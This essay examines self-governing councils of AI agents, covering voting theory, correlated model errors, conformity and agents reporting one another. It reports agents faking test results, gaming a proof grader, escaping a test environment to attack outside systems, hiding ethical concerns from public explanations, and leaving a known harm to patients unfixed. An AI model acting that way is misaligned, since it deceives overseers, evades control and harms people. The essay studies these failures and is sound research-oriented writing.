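# Self-governing councils of AI agents: voting, accusations between members, and who checks the checker

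## What a council of AI agents is

A council of AI agents is a group of AI agents whose collective decisions bind its own members. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools and memory to act over many steps. Members deliberate and vote. In some designs they also report one another for breaking rules, investigate the reports and remove members they find at fault. Researchers have built several such groups as experiments, and at least one company, EvoMap, advertises a council that governs a working network of agents.

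Suppose seven agents, A to G, maintain a shared code library. Each submits changes and has a vote, and together they can suspend a member. They act for the company that owns the library. The company is their principal, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. A tells the other members that G has been submitting faked test results. G attaches logs that show its code passing every test, but A says those tests never ran.

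A's message is an accusation, meaning a report by one agent that a named agent broke a rule, made to a body that can act on it. A complaint in a chat channel that nobody with power over G reads would not count. Adjudication is the procedure that turns an accusation into a finding and, if the council upholds the accusation, a sanction, which is any penalty the council can impose, from a warning to removal. The checker is whoever or whatever judges whether G broke the rule. It could be another member, a separate model, a program that reruns G's tests, or a person at the company.

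The charge against G is realistic. On EvoMap's network, agents share reusable instructions for solving tasks, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behind EvoMap*, analysed more than 1.5 million of them. An agent that uploads an item supplies logs from its own machine as evidence that the item works, and nobody independently verifies them. Over 84 percent of the approved items passed on tests that proved nothing, such as a command that only prints a line of text. Agents had a reason to upload items, since approval earns credits even if no other agent ever uses them, and 98 percent of items were never used by another agent. We can't tell from these figures whether an agent was dishonest or lazy, because the log would be the same either way.

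### What sets a council apart

The word "council" already has a looser use. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a small program called LLM Council, and Language Log's *LLM Council* reproduces his description. The program sends a user's question to several language models, has them review and rank one another's answers, and then has a "chairman" model write the final response. A model that the others rank last isn't penalized and still receives the next question.

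People also confuse councils with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, often a human. The debaters supply arguments, but the judge, who isn't one of them, makes the decision. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites their work among safety proposals that are implicitly multi-agent.

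A supervisor agent set over workers is closer to a council, because its decisions are binding, but the workers have no say in them and can't discipline the supervisor. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes such a hierarchy at the software company Cursor, where planner agents create tasks, hundreds of workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin's team had first tried giving the agents equal status and letting them claim tasks through a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, mostly because they spent their time waiting for one another. A better file system fixed some of that, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team likewise finds that agents cooperate well when they treat each other as tools, but have trouble when they must deal with long-lived peers and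 no clear hierarchy. Both findings concern the division of labour, and a group could assign work through a planner while still trying its members by vote. Even so, they suggest that a group of seven equal agents may not run itself smoothly.

A group of agents is a council if its decisions bind the members who made them. A decision can be binding without taking effect automatically. bemindlabs' *Council* documents a software project in which agents can vote on questions such as whether to retire an agent, and a binding outcome creates a task for someone else to carry out. The group is a council only if whoever receives the task has to do it, since a vote they can ignore is just advice.

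### Three degrees of self-government

At the lowest degree, agents only advise the people who decide. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, announced a system that has a team of agents review each proposed code change. The agents search for bugs in parallel, filter out false alarms and rank the remaining bugs by severity. Engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect, yet approving the change is "still a human call". Strictly speaking, this team isn't a council, because its findings aren't binding.

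At the next degree up, agents apply rules that people wrote. The clearest example, which predates language-model agents, is the 2012 simulation in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* by Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis. Simple software agents draw on a shared pool of resources. One agent monitors the others, and another punishes overuse with a series of penalties that the researchers fixed beforehand: suspension for five rounds, then ten, then fifteen, then expulsion. No human approves the individual penalties. The agents vote only on which of two ready-made methods to use for sharing out the pool. The seven agents with the code library also belong at this degree if the company wrote the rule against faked tests.

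At the highest degree of self-government, agents write and amend the rules themselves. EvoMap claims its own council works this way. Its *Autonomous AI Governance* uses the slogan "Humans observe, agents decide" and states that people cannot override the result and that proposals may cover policy changes. According to EvoMap's more detailed guide, *Council*, agents elect the members, a proposal needs a seconder within 30 minutes and 60 percent approval to pass, and the system automatically merges approved code changes.

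Three details weaken the claim somewhat. The guide lists three kinds of proposal (projects, code reviews and general tasks), and approving any of them does not automatically change the council's own rules. The guide also lists no power to suspend or expel a member. The whole network runs through one central hub, so "cannot override" is best read as a promise about how the company will behave.

Research prototypes fit the description better. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), language-model agents share a simulated fishery. They choose their catch, discuss possible rules, write them as short Python programs and vote, and every law they enact stays in force in later rounds. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared when scarcity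 was fatal. The agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026) vote to add, modify or repeal rules in plain language, which then become part of each agent's instructions. Unlike laws in code, which take effect whether or not an agent agrees with them, these rules work only as far as agents follow them. Researchers, not the agents, built the voting systems in both experiments. *AgentCity* (2026) is a more elaborate design, with separate branches of government for agents.

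### Why build one, and the first objection

The main argument for giving agents this much authority is that they act faster, and in greater volume, than people can review. Anthropic reports that code output per engineer grew 200 percent in a year and that many changes were skimmed instead of read properly. By May 2026, AI wrote over 80 percent of new code at one frontier developer, according to National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself*. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’* that manual checks and periodic reviews cannot keep pace with decisions made at machine speed.

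Almeida et al. use that premise to argue for continuous oversight that keeps humans in control, and a company could also just slow its agents down, so the premise doesn't lead directly to a council. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues more specifically that well-behaved agents can still behave badly as a group, especially where restraint puts an agent at a disadvantage. Norms, reputation and law give people reasons for restraint, but agents have no equivalent yet. A council with power over its members is one way to provide such reasons.

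The first objection is that the members may share the fault they are supposed to catch, a problem known as correlated errors. If all seven agents run on the same model, whatever led G to fake its tests may also lead C to approve them. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson warns that misalignment that arises during a task might correlate dangerously across copies of a model. National Law Review recounts an incident in which more than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems to pass a test. They coordinated on a makeshift message board and none alerted a researcher, so a council drawn from them would have had no accuser.

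Faults can also spread through conversation. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents with memory files share a group chat. She describes the danger that one agent invents a detail, others write it down, and still others base decisions on it.

But the fault need not spread to every agent. *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* in The Indian Express summarises an experiment, published by Google DeepMind in September 2026, in which 100 agents worked on mathematical conjectures. Within an hour, some agents had found a way to cheat and shared it. Others, without human prompting, audited the fraudulent proofs, warned their peers and lodged complaints.

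### Where the idea comes from

Human communities that police themselves also face this difficulty. When farmers share a canal, the one who checks how much water you take also draws from it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent decades studying groups that share a fishery, a forest or an irrigation system. Standard theory predicted that each user would take too much until the resource collapsed, unless a private owner or a government stepped in. Ostrom found many communities that had prevented this without either. In data from Nepal that grew to cover 229 irrigation systems, farmer-run systems generally outperformed government-run ones.

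She first looked for specific rules that the successful communities had in common, and gave up because the rules varied too much from place to place. What she published in 1990 was a list of eight broader regularities, her "design principles". Four of them bear directly on councils:

- Members help make the rules. Most of the people a rule affects can take part in writing and changing it.
- Monitors answer to members. Whoever watches for violations is a user of the resource or is accountable to the users.
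- Sanctions are graduated. They start very low and grow heavier if the same member breaks the rules again, so G's first faked test would bring a warning or a short suspension.
- Members can settle disputes cheaply, which in practice means quickly and close to home.

These principles are patterns in case studies, and Ostrom later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a better name. They have held up reasonably well. In a later review of more than 100 studies, two-thirds confirmed that lasting systems show most of the principles and failed ones don't. In laboratory experiments, Ostrom and her colleagues let people pay to fine one another for overusing a shared resource. Participants did this so freely that the cost substantially reduced their net returns, and a few fines looked like revenge. Groups that could talk first and then chose their own system of fines reached 90 percent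 of the best possible result.

Jeremy Pitt, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, applied the principles to software. He and his co-authors wrote six of the eight as formal rules that a program can follow, including exclusion by "jury", where the members vote on whether to expel an offender. They then simulated a group of 100 members and 20 outsiders. In the most demanding setting, half of each group was prone to take more than its due, and some members also overdrew by accident. The researchers added the principles in stages and ran the simulation 100 times at each stage. The last column shows how much of the resource agents used in total, in thousands of units, against a theoretical maximum of 2,002.

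| Rules in force | Outcome | Resource used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear membership, a sharing method, a vote on that method | Four-fifths of the pools ran dry before round 140 | 765 |
| The same, plus monitoring and expulsion for a first offence | Very few pools ran dry early, but well over half the members lost their place | 1,000 |
| The same, with graduated sanctions | No pool ran dry, and many more members stayed | 1,537 |
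| The same, plus appeals | Very few pools ran dry, and more members stayed still | 1,581 |

Graduated sanctions produced the largest gain in the table. Expelling members for a first offence removed those who had only made a mistake. Appeals helped less, partly because some deliberate offenders won theirs and had less reason to reform.

Pitt and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for an institution of this kind to last. When every member obeyed the rules, frequent monitoring drew so much from the pool that it ran out in all 100 runs, and resource use fell from 1,987 to 405. The benefit of checking depends on how many members cheat, which a real council won't know in advance.

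Pitt continued this line of work with Mertzani in a 2024 course, *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, which uses the cheering and heckling in the assemblies of classical Athens as a model for how a group might reach consensus. The DeepMind researchers also recommend graduated sanctions and collective-choice rules for swarms of language-model agents.

The 2012 simulation leaves out most of what makes A's accusation hard to resolve. Its monitor is assumed to observe and report with complete reliability, and the agent that imposes a sanction also hears the appeal against it. In the code library, the monitor is A, who may be mistaken or lying, and G has a vote.

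## How a council reaches a decision

Suppose the seven agents vote on A's accusation, and four votes are enough to find against G. For now, we ignore G's personal stake and treat all seven as ordinary voters. The usual reason to trust such a vote is that groups make fewer mistakes than their members do, which has been proved as a theorem that holds under certain conditions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

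The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the jury theorem in 1785. It applies when there are two options, one of them correct, and each voter picks the correct one more often than not. Voters must also err independently, so that one voter's mistake on a case doesn't make another's more or less likely. If these conditions hold and the voters are equally reliable, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

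If each of the seven members is independently right 70 percent of the time, the chance that exactly k of them are right is the number of ways to choose k members out of seven, multiplied by 0.7^k × 0.3^(7−k). For four, five, six and seven correct votes, this gives 0.227, 0.318, 0.247 and 0.082. These add up to 0.874, so the council is right about 87 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single member. With 21 such members, the figure would pass 97 percent.

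A majority vote is less accurate than a single member's judgment if members are wrong more often than right. Seven members who are each right 40 percent of the time reach a correct majority only 29 percent of the time. This can happen even to a council with a good overall record, because a skilful forger will produce the kind of log that its members tend to misread.

Bad votes also make the council less reliable. If two of the seven members always vote wrongly, at least four of the other five must be right for the council to decide correctly. The chance of that is 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5, or about 53 percent, compared with 70 percent for each of the five deciding alone. The result is the same whether the two are colluding or broken.

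Assuming that a vote has only two options can cause trouble, because many charges combine several questions. Suppose G broke the rule only if the tests never ran and G wrote the log. Three members believe both. Two believe the tests never ran but blame a faulty tool for the log. Two believe the tests ran and G then wrote the log by hand. The council then agrees by five votes to two that the tests never ran, and by five to two that G wrote the log, but clears G by four to three. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) cites it as a reason to have agents exchange arguments before they vote. Discussion may not remove the conflict, so a council should decide in advance whether to vote on the separate questions or on the verdict.

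### How often models make the same mistake

Making errors independently of one another is the hardest condition for language models to meet. Statisticians measure the effect of correlated errors with an effective number of voters, n/(1+(n−1)ρ), where n is the size of the group and ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. Seven members with independent errors (ρ = 0) count as seven voters, but if ρ is 0.5 they count as 7/(1+6×0.5), or 1.75. Adding members then hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

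The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain, not how accurate the majority will be. Suppose the seven members give identical verdicts on a random half of cases, because they learned the same habit in training, and judge independently on the other half. The correlation is then 0.5, and the majority is right 79 percent of the time, which is still better than a single member's 70 percent. But all seven agree on the wrong answer in 15 percent of cases, compared with about one case in 4,600 if their errors were independent.

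*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice tests. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another, with more options per question, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

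Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a panel of nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached a correct majority about 94 percent of the time, but the panel did so only 72 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong in 9 percent of cases. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

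Some of those errors are debatable because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the sentences. But even where at least 80 percent of them agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between four and six. Forecasting shows a similar contrast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

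Seating models from different developers reduces the correlation between members only slightly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between models of different families. In Kohli's panel, the three most similar pairs each consisted of models from different companies.

Mixing strong and weak models increases independence more. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. They tested leading commercial models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The errors of a leading model and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07. The table gives their results on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark.

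| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

Independent judges are worth adding to a council only if they are competent enough. Adding the small models doubled the effective number of votes, but the three leading models alone had the most accurate majority. Accuracy rose slightly from six judges to eleven, perhaps partly because ties counted as errors and eleven judges can't tie. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate, with 71 percent against 68 for GPT, Claude and Grok.

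Voting works worst when all the members are copies of one model. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* describes a 2026 test in which three runs of a Gemini model voted on questions about video clips. The majority vote scored 77.4 percent, lower than the 78.5 percent from a single ordinary call, because the runs kept repeating the same misreadings.

No voting rule can produce the right answer if no member of the council has it. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a mathematics test, and on 17 of the 330 problems every model was wrong. Chen also proves that the correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to work out how often all of them will be wrong together, so a company that wants to know this has to test the whole council.

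A council can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time and the best single model 90.5 percent, and several of the other papers report the same pattern. But replacing the council with its best member would require an answer key to identify that member, and there is none for a new accusation. It is fairer to compare the council with a member chosen at random. In Kohli's main test, the average judge was right 67.5 percent of the time and the panel 72 percent, a real but modest improvement.

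### Choosing a voting rule

Under a simple majority, the council treats upholding a false charge and rejecting a true one alike. A higher threshold protects the accused but lets more true charges fail. The table assumes seven members who are each right 70 percent of the time and err independently. In the last two columns, two of the seven instead vote the same way whatever the evidence.

| Votes needed against G | True charge upheld | False charge upheld | True charge upheld, two always vote for G | False charge upheld, two always vote against G |
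| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (majority) | 87% | 13% | 53% | 47% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% | 17% | 16% |
| 6 | 33% | 0.4% | 0% | 3% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 8% | 0.02% | 0% | 0.2% |

EvoMap's threshold of 60 percent would require five votes in a council this size. That rule cuts wrongful findings from 13 percent to 3 percent, but more than a third of true charges fail, and two committed allies of G can block most of the rest. Unanimity gives every member a veto, and it protects the innocent less than the table suggests because members' errors are correlated. In the example where members think alike on half of all cases, a unanimous council would uphold 15 percent of false charges. For the same reason, a nearly unanimous vote by similar agents, like those in the Emergence World simulation, is weaker evidence than the same vote by independent agents.

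A council can give some members' votes more weight than others. If members err independently and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of that member's odds of being right. A member who is right 90 percent of the time then gets about five times the weight of one who is right 60 percent of the time. In a council with one member at 90 percent and six at 60, the strong member is outvoted only if all six others oppose it.

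It is hard to know how likely each voter is to be right. Johnson's protocol, which a community of agents would use to decide what to accept into a shared knowledge base, scores agents on their past votes. Each agent starts with one success and one failure on its record. It gains a success when its vote matches the final decision and a failure when it doesn't. Its local reputation is the share of successes, so after eight matches and two mismatches it is 9/12, or 0.75. Johnson combines this with a second score, based on how other trusted agents rate the voter, and caps the weight any agent can have.

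An agent that correctly opposes a mistaken majority loses reputation under this rule, at least until a later dispute overturns the decision. Johnson acknowledges that the argument for the scheme is circular, since reputation favours honest agents only if they already hold most of the weight.

Johnson tested a simplified version in a simulation. One hundred scripted agents, none of them language models, voted on 1,000 items in panels of five. Forty percent were honest, and the rest included agents programmed to approve everything, manipulate votes or copy the voter with the highest reputation. With the full protocol, 82.6 percent of accepted items were good, compared with 79.1 percent under a simple majority. When only a quarter of the agents were honest, the full protocol reached 80.7 percent and the simple majority 74.0. Removing the reputation weights lowered the share of good items by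 3.2 percentage points when 40 percent of agents were honest and by 6.9 points when a quarter were.

Weighting votes can't correct errors that the members share. When Kohli used the answer key to weight each judge's vote by its measured accuracy, the panel's score rose only from 72.0 to 72.2 percent.

Instead of voting, a council can talk until its members agree. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Voting or Consensus?* (2025). Three agents, all running the same Llama 3 model from 2024 but playing different experts, discussed questions from six standard tests. Under the consensus rules, they revised a shared answer until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them accepted it, depending on the rule. Under the voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then chose among the proposed answers by voting for one, ranking them, approving as many as they liked,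 or dividing 25 points among them.

| Test | Voting | Consensus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder specialist knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step reasoning (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on the three knowledge tests, while voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 on the three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches factual errors through repeated checking, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. Voting's lead comes almost entirely from the murder mysteries and the reading test, and the two approaches tied on StrategyQA. Consensus was better at recognising that a reading question had no answer in the text.

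I wouldn't choose a council's decision rule from these figures alone. Judging A's charge takes both knowledge of the rules and reasoning about the logs, and the agents in the experiment had no stake in the outcome.

Under one of the voting rules, agents could approve as many answers as they liked. They often approved all of them, and 59 percent of those discussions ended without a decision. In routine cases, Johnson's protocol passes a contribution if no eligible agent objects within a few hours, so an agent that would approve anything has no effect. The drawback is that silence from members who never looked at the contribution also counts as consent.

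### When members vote for themselves

Members can also have something to gain from the result. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) describes a lawmaking game for language models. In each round, every agent proposes a rule for a dilemma in AI regulation, argues for it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. The agent whose proposal wins earns 10 points, and a tie earns 5. The agents can see all earlier votes and scores.

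In groups of five copies of one model, some models mostly voted for themselves. Llama 2 did so in 87 percent of rounds and Qwen 3 in 74 percent. In groups of ten different models, self-voting rates ranged from 3 percent for Gemma 3 to 44 percent for Llama 3. Agents that received a vote returned it in the next round 45 percent of the time in single-model groups and 16 percent of the time in mixed groups.

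Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity suppresses self-support. However, the uniform groups were half the size of the diverse ones, and an agent voting at random would pick itself 20 percent of the time in a group of five and 10 percent in a group of ten. Chance would also produce a higher rate of returned votes in the smaller groups. Group size accounts for some of the difference, but it can't explain a rate of 87 percent.

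In the mixed groups, 30 of 120 rounds ended with no winner. When ten agents vote on ten proposals and some stay loyal to their own, often no proposal takes the lead. A council that must choose between a warning, a suspension and removal could get stuck the same way, so it needs a rule for ties and probably a first vote that reduces the options to two. NomicLaw gives points for winning and none for writing a good law, so it shows how agents vote when they want to win, whereas Condorcet assumed voters who want to be right.

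### What discussion does to the vote

Discussion can improve a decision, since one agent may have noticed something in the logs that another missed. It can also lead both to the same wrong answer. Psychologists distinguish informational conformity, where you change your mind because the others may know something you don't, from normative conformity, where you go along with the group to be accepted or to avoid conflict.

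Language models seem especially prone to following others. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares group discussions among people and among models, and the models moved further towards their peers' current answers than people did. This conformity helped groups when it spread useful information and hurt them when it suppressed a good minority view.

Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, measured how badly majority voting can fail under social pressure. Six open-weight models first judged alone whether a text was unsafe, then judged it again after reading one line from each of six invented peers. In the control condition all six peers abstained, and in the main condition all six gave the same wrong answer. The panel flagged a text if at least four of its six members did.

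| What the models saw | Average model's false alarms | Panel's false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who wrongly call the text unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

On their own, all six models called the harmless question "What's the best way to gut a fish?" safe, but all six changed their verdict after the peers' message. In the first row of the table, voting reduced the error rate, as Condorcet would predict. In the second row, the average model was wrong more often than right, but voting still reduced the error rate because a three-to-three tie counted as "safe". In the last row, voting increased the error rate because at least four of the six models erred on every harmless text.

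Models went along with peers pushing them towards "unsafe" 75 percent of the time, but with peers pushing them towards "safe" only 17 percent of the time. If agents treat accusations the same way, a few messages repeating A's charge would hurt G more than a few messages defending G would help it. However, Hu and Qu tested content labels, not accusations, and their peers were fixed lines of text that couldn't answer questions. Their models were also mostly small, and results for newer commercial models varied. GPT-5.4 mini changed between 12 and 58 percent of its correct verdicts, depending on the dataset.

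A single confident speaker can be enough to change a model's verdict. When Hu and Qu replaced the peers with one supposed senior authority who called harmful texts safe, one model gave up 99 percent of its correct verdicts, and two models gave up none. A group can also give a speaker authority. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, showed models a history in which other agents had repeatedly backed one speaker. Four of six models then followed that speaker more often, on a matter where the speaker had no special knowledge.

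Longer discussion doesn't reliably correct these errors. When Kaesberg and colleagues varied the number of discussion rounds before the vote from one to ten, accuracy tended to fall slightly as rounds were added, apart from a jump at the tenth. Agents were also less willing to challenge a final answer after reading the discussion that led to it.

### Secret and simultaneous ballots

Simultaneous and secret ballots are easy to confuse. In a simultaneous ballot, nobody sees a vote until everyone has voted, which prevents copying. In a secret ballot, nobody ever learns who voted for what, which also removes the fear of being seen to dissent.

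Bito and colleagues tested whether a secret ballot affects how much models conform. They told each of six models that it was one of 20 participants choosing between an apple and a banana to display in a room, gave it a preference, and reported that several others preferred the other fruit. The two conditions differed only in a sentence saying whether the ballot was named or secret. Four of the six models conformed more when it was named. Five of the six conformed more when they also learned that the vote would count in their performance review. Because the choice had no right answer, the experiment isolates social pressure well, but it doesn't measure how many correct verdicts a secret ballot would save.

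Agents can vote simultaneously using a procedure called commit-reveal. Each agent combines its vote with a random number, runs the result through a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and publishes the output. Once every agent has published, they all reveal their votes and random numbers, and anyone can check these against the published outputs. Without the random number, an observer could run "guilty" and "not guilty" through the function and see which result matched an agent's published output.

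In Johnson's simulation, hiding votes until voting closed was the most valuable part of the protocol. Without it, precision fell by 8.2 percentage points in the milder setting and 8.6 in the harsher one. Some of the agents were programmed to copy the most reputable voter, so hiding that voter's choice was certain to help. The simulation supports hiding votes to the extent that real agents copy reputable voters in the same way.

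Commit-reveal makes votes public afterwards, so a member that fears retaliation still has the same reason to conform. A fully secret ballot removes that reason, but makes it harder to notice that D votes to clear G every time. Johnson suggests a compromise in which each agent can verify that its own vote counted, but nobody can link other agents' votes to their names.

Pressure may affect what agents say more than how they vote. In a pilot for *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents cast 672 ballots on a proposal that came with a warning of severe harm. Some also received a threat, a reward for staying silent or an instruction not to criticise the proposal. None of these clearly changed how often they approved it. But when resources were fatally scarce, agents that reasoned before answering were 18.8 percentage points more likely to record an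 ethical concern privately and leave ethical language out of their public explanation. A council that reads only the public explanations would miss those concerns.

What members hear before voting still influences them under either kind of ballot. In Hu and Qu's experiment, telling a model to think independently restored only 44 percent of the verdicts that had shifted. Collecting opinions before the discussion starts works better. When Kaesberg and colleagues made every agent draft its own answer first, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. When the agents also stopped conversing and saw only one another's latest answers, accuracy rose by 7.4 points under the voting rules.

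For the code library, this suggests that each member should examine G's logs alone and submit a sealed verdict with reasons. The council could then discuss the case, vote again, and compare the two results. If three members changed sides after one speech that offered no new evidence, the first vote is probably more reliable.

### Agreement when some members lie

So far, every member has seen the same count. But without a trusted party to collect the votes, a liar can tell B that it voted to suspend G and tell C that it voted to clear G. B and C may then get different totals and act on different verdicts, so half the council accepts G's code and the other half rejects it.

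Computer scientists call this problem Byzantine agreement, after a story about generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan even though some of them are traitors. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport solved it in the early 1980s. If members can't sign their messages, n members can be sure of agreeing despite f liars only if n is at least 3f+1. Seven members can therefore tolerate two liars, but six can tolerate only one.

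A council of three can't reliably reach agreement if one member lies. Suppose A tells B that it votes to suspend, and G tells B, "A told me it votes to clear." B can't tell whether G is misreporting A or A gave the two of them different answers, because B receives the same messages either way. Six members with two liars have the same problem, since they can be grouped into three pairs, with each pair acting as one member. With seven, the members can relay what they have heard over three rounds and take majorities of the reports, and the five honest members will outweigh the two liars.

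Unforgeable signatures change the result, provided that messages arrive on time. G can no longer invent a vote for A, and if A signs two contradictory votes, B and C can compare them and catch A. A central server that publishes one tally, as EvoMap's hub could, also removes the problem, but the members then have to trust whoever runs the server.

Byzantine agreement guarantees that the honest members reach the same verdict, but not that the verdict is true. The definition requires that if all honest members start with the same opinion, they end with it, so five honest members must all clear G if they all believe a forged log. Johnson makes the same distinction between getting computers to agree on a shared record and getting agents to judge quality well. A council of seven with two liars and five honest members who are each right 70 percent of the time could agree on every case and still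 be right only 53 percent of the time.

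## When agents report one another

A council can only judge the cases that reach it. Before the seven agents can vote on G, one of them has to notice that G's tests never ran. It may warn B and C, but to open a case it has to file an accusation with the council, and another member has to read the accusation and take it up. Any of these steps can fail even if the others work.

### The DeepMind swarm

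In the Google DeepMind experiment mentioned earlier, the agents' warnings and complaints had no effect. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe it in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and browse a shared library, to which the system automatically added every proof that passed the grader. Their instructions forbade cheating, with zero credit for any attempt to cheat.

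According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the agents honestly solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them found a flaw in the grader that let fake proofs pass. Other agents, browsing the library for useful techniques, came across the fakes and worked out the method. Within 27 minutes the system had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

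| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and tried to stop it |
| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

The converts had practical reasons to start cheating. Each problem locked permanently once an agent submitted a passing proof, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. They could also see that nobody punished the cheats, and one convert wrote that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

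The whistleblowers tried almost everything they could. One agent, prover-beta, audited the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake, demanded disqualifications and stopped work in protest. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to strip the cheaters of credit and reopen the problems. Clark (2026) recounts in *Import AI 472* that several agents, including some that had cheated, also proposed technical fixes to the grader.

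The agents sent their complaints to a feedback address that nobody monitored during the run, and the researchers read them afterwards. Agents could not dispute a proof, remove a fake from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it, so their many complaints were not, strictly speaking, accusations.

A monitored address might not have been enough either, because the cheat spread so quickly. EvoMap's council allows up to 30 minutes for a member to second a proposal, and by then no problems would have been left. A slower council could still have undone the damage, as prover-phi asked.

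Thirty-eight percent of the agents noticed the cheating, and nearly two-thirds of those objected to it, a high rate given that no instruction required them to. The technology site tbreak reports that independent runs produced the same split between cheaters, converts and whistleblowers. However, prover-phi suspected that the researchers had planted the open problems to test its alignment. If other agents suspected this too, they may have objected more than they would in ordinary work.

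### Noticing without acting

Most of the swarm missed the cheating because it was over quickly. Agents in a team can also miss a problem because none of them thinks it is their job to look. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between them. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders.

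With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. With two of the weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to find out that it missed sick patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to fix it. Some agents passed the problem to a colleague or explained it away.

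Across all five models, the estimated gap was 24 points. It fell to 17 after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program and discovered the harm, and to 4 after they also accounted for whether anyone had tried to fix it. On this task, failing to act on a known problem seems to have mattered more than failing to notice one. These behaviours explained the gap much less clearly on a second task, a news recommender.

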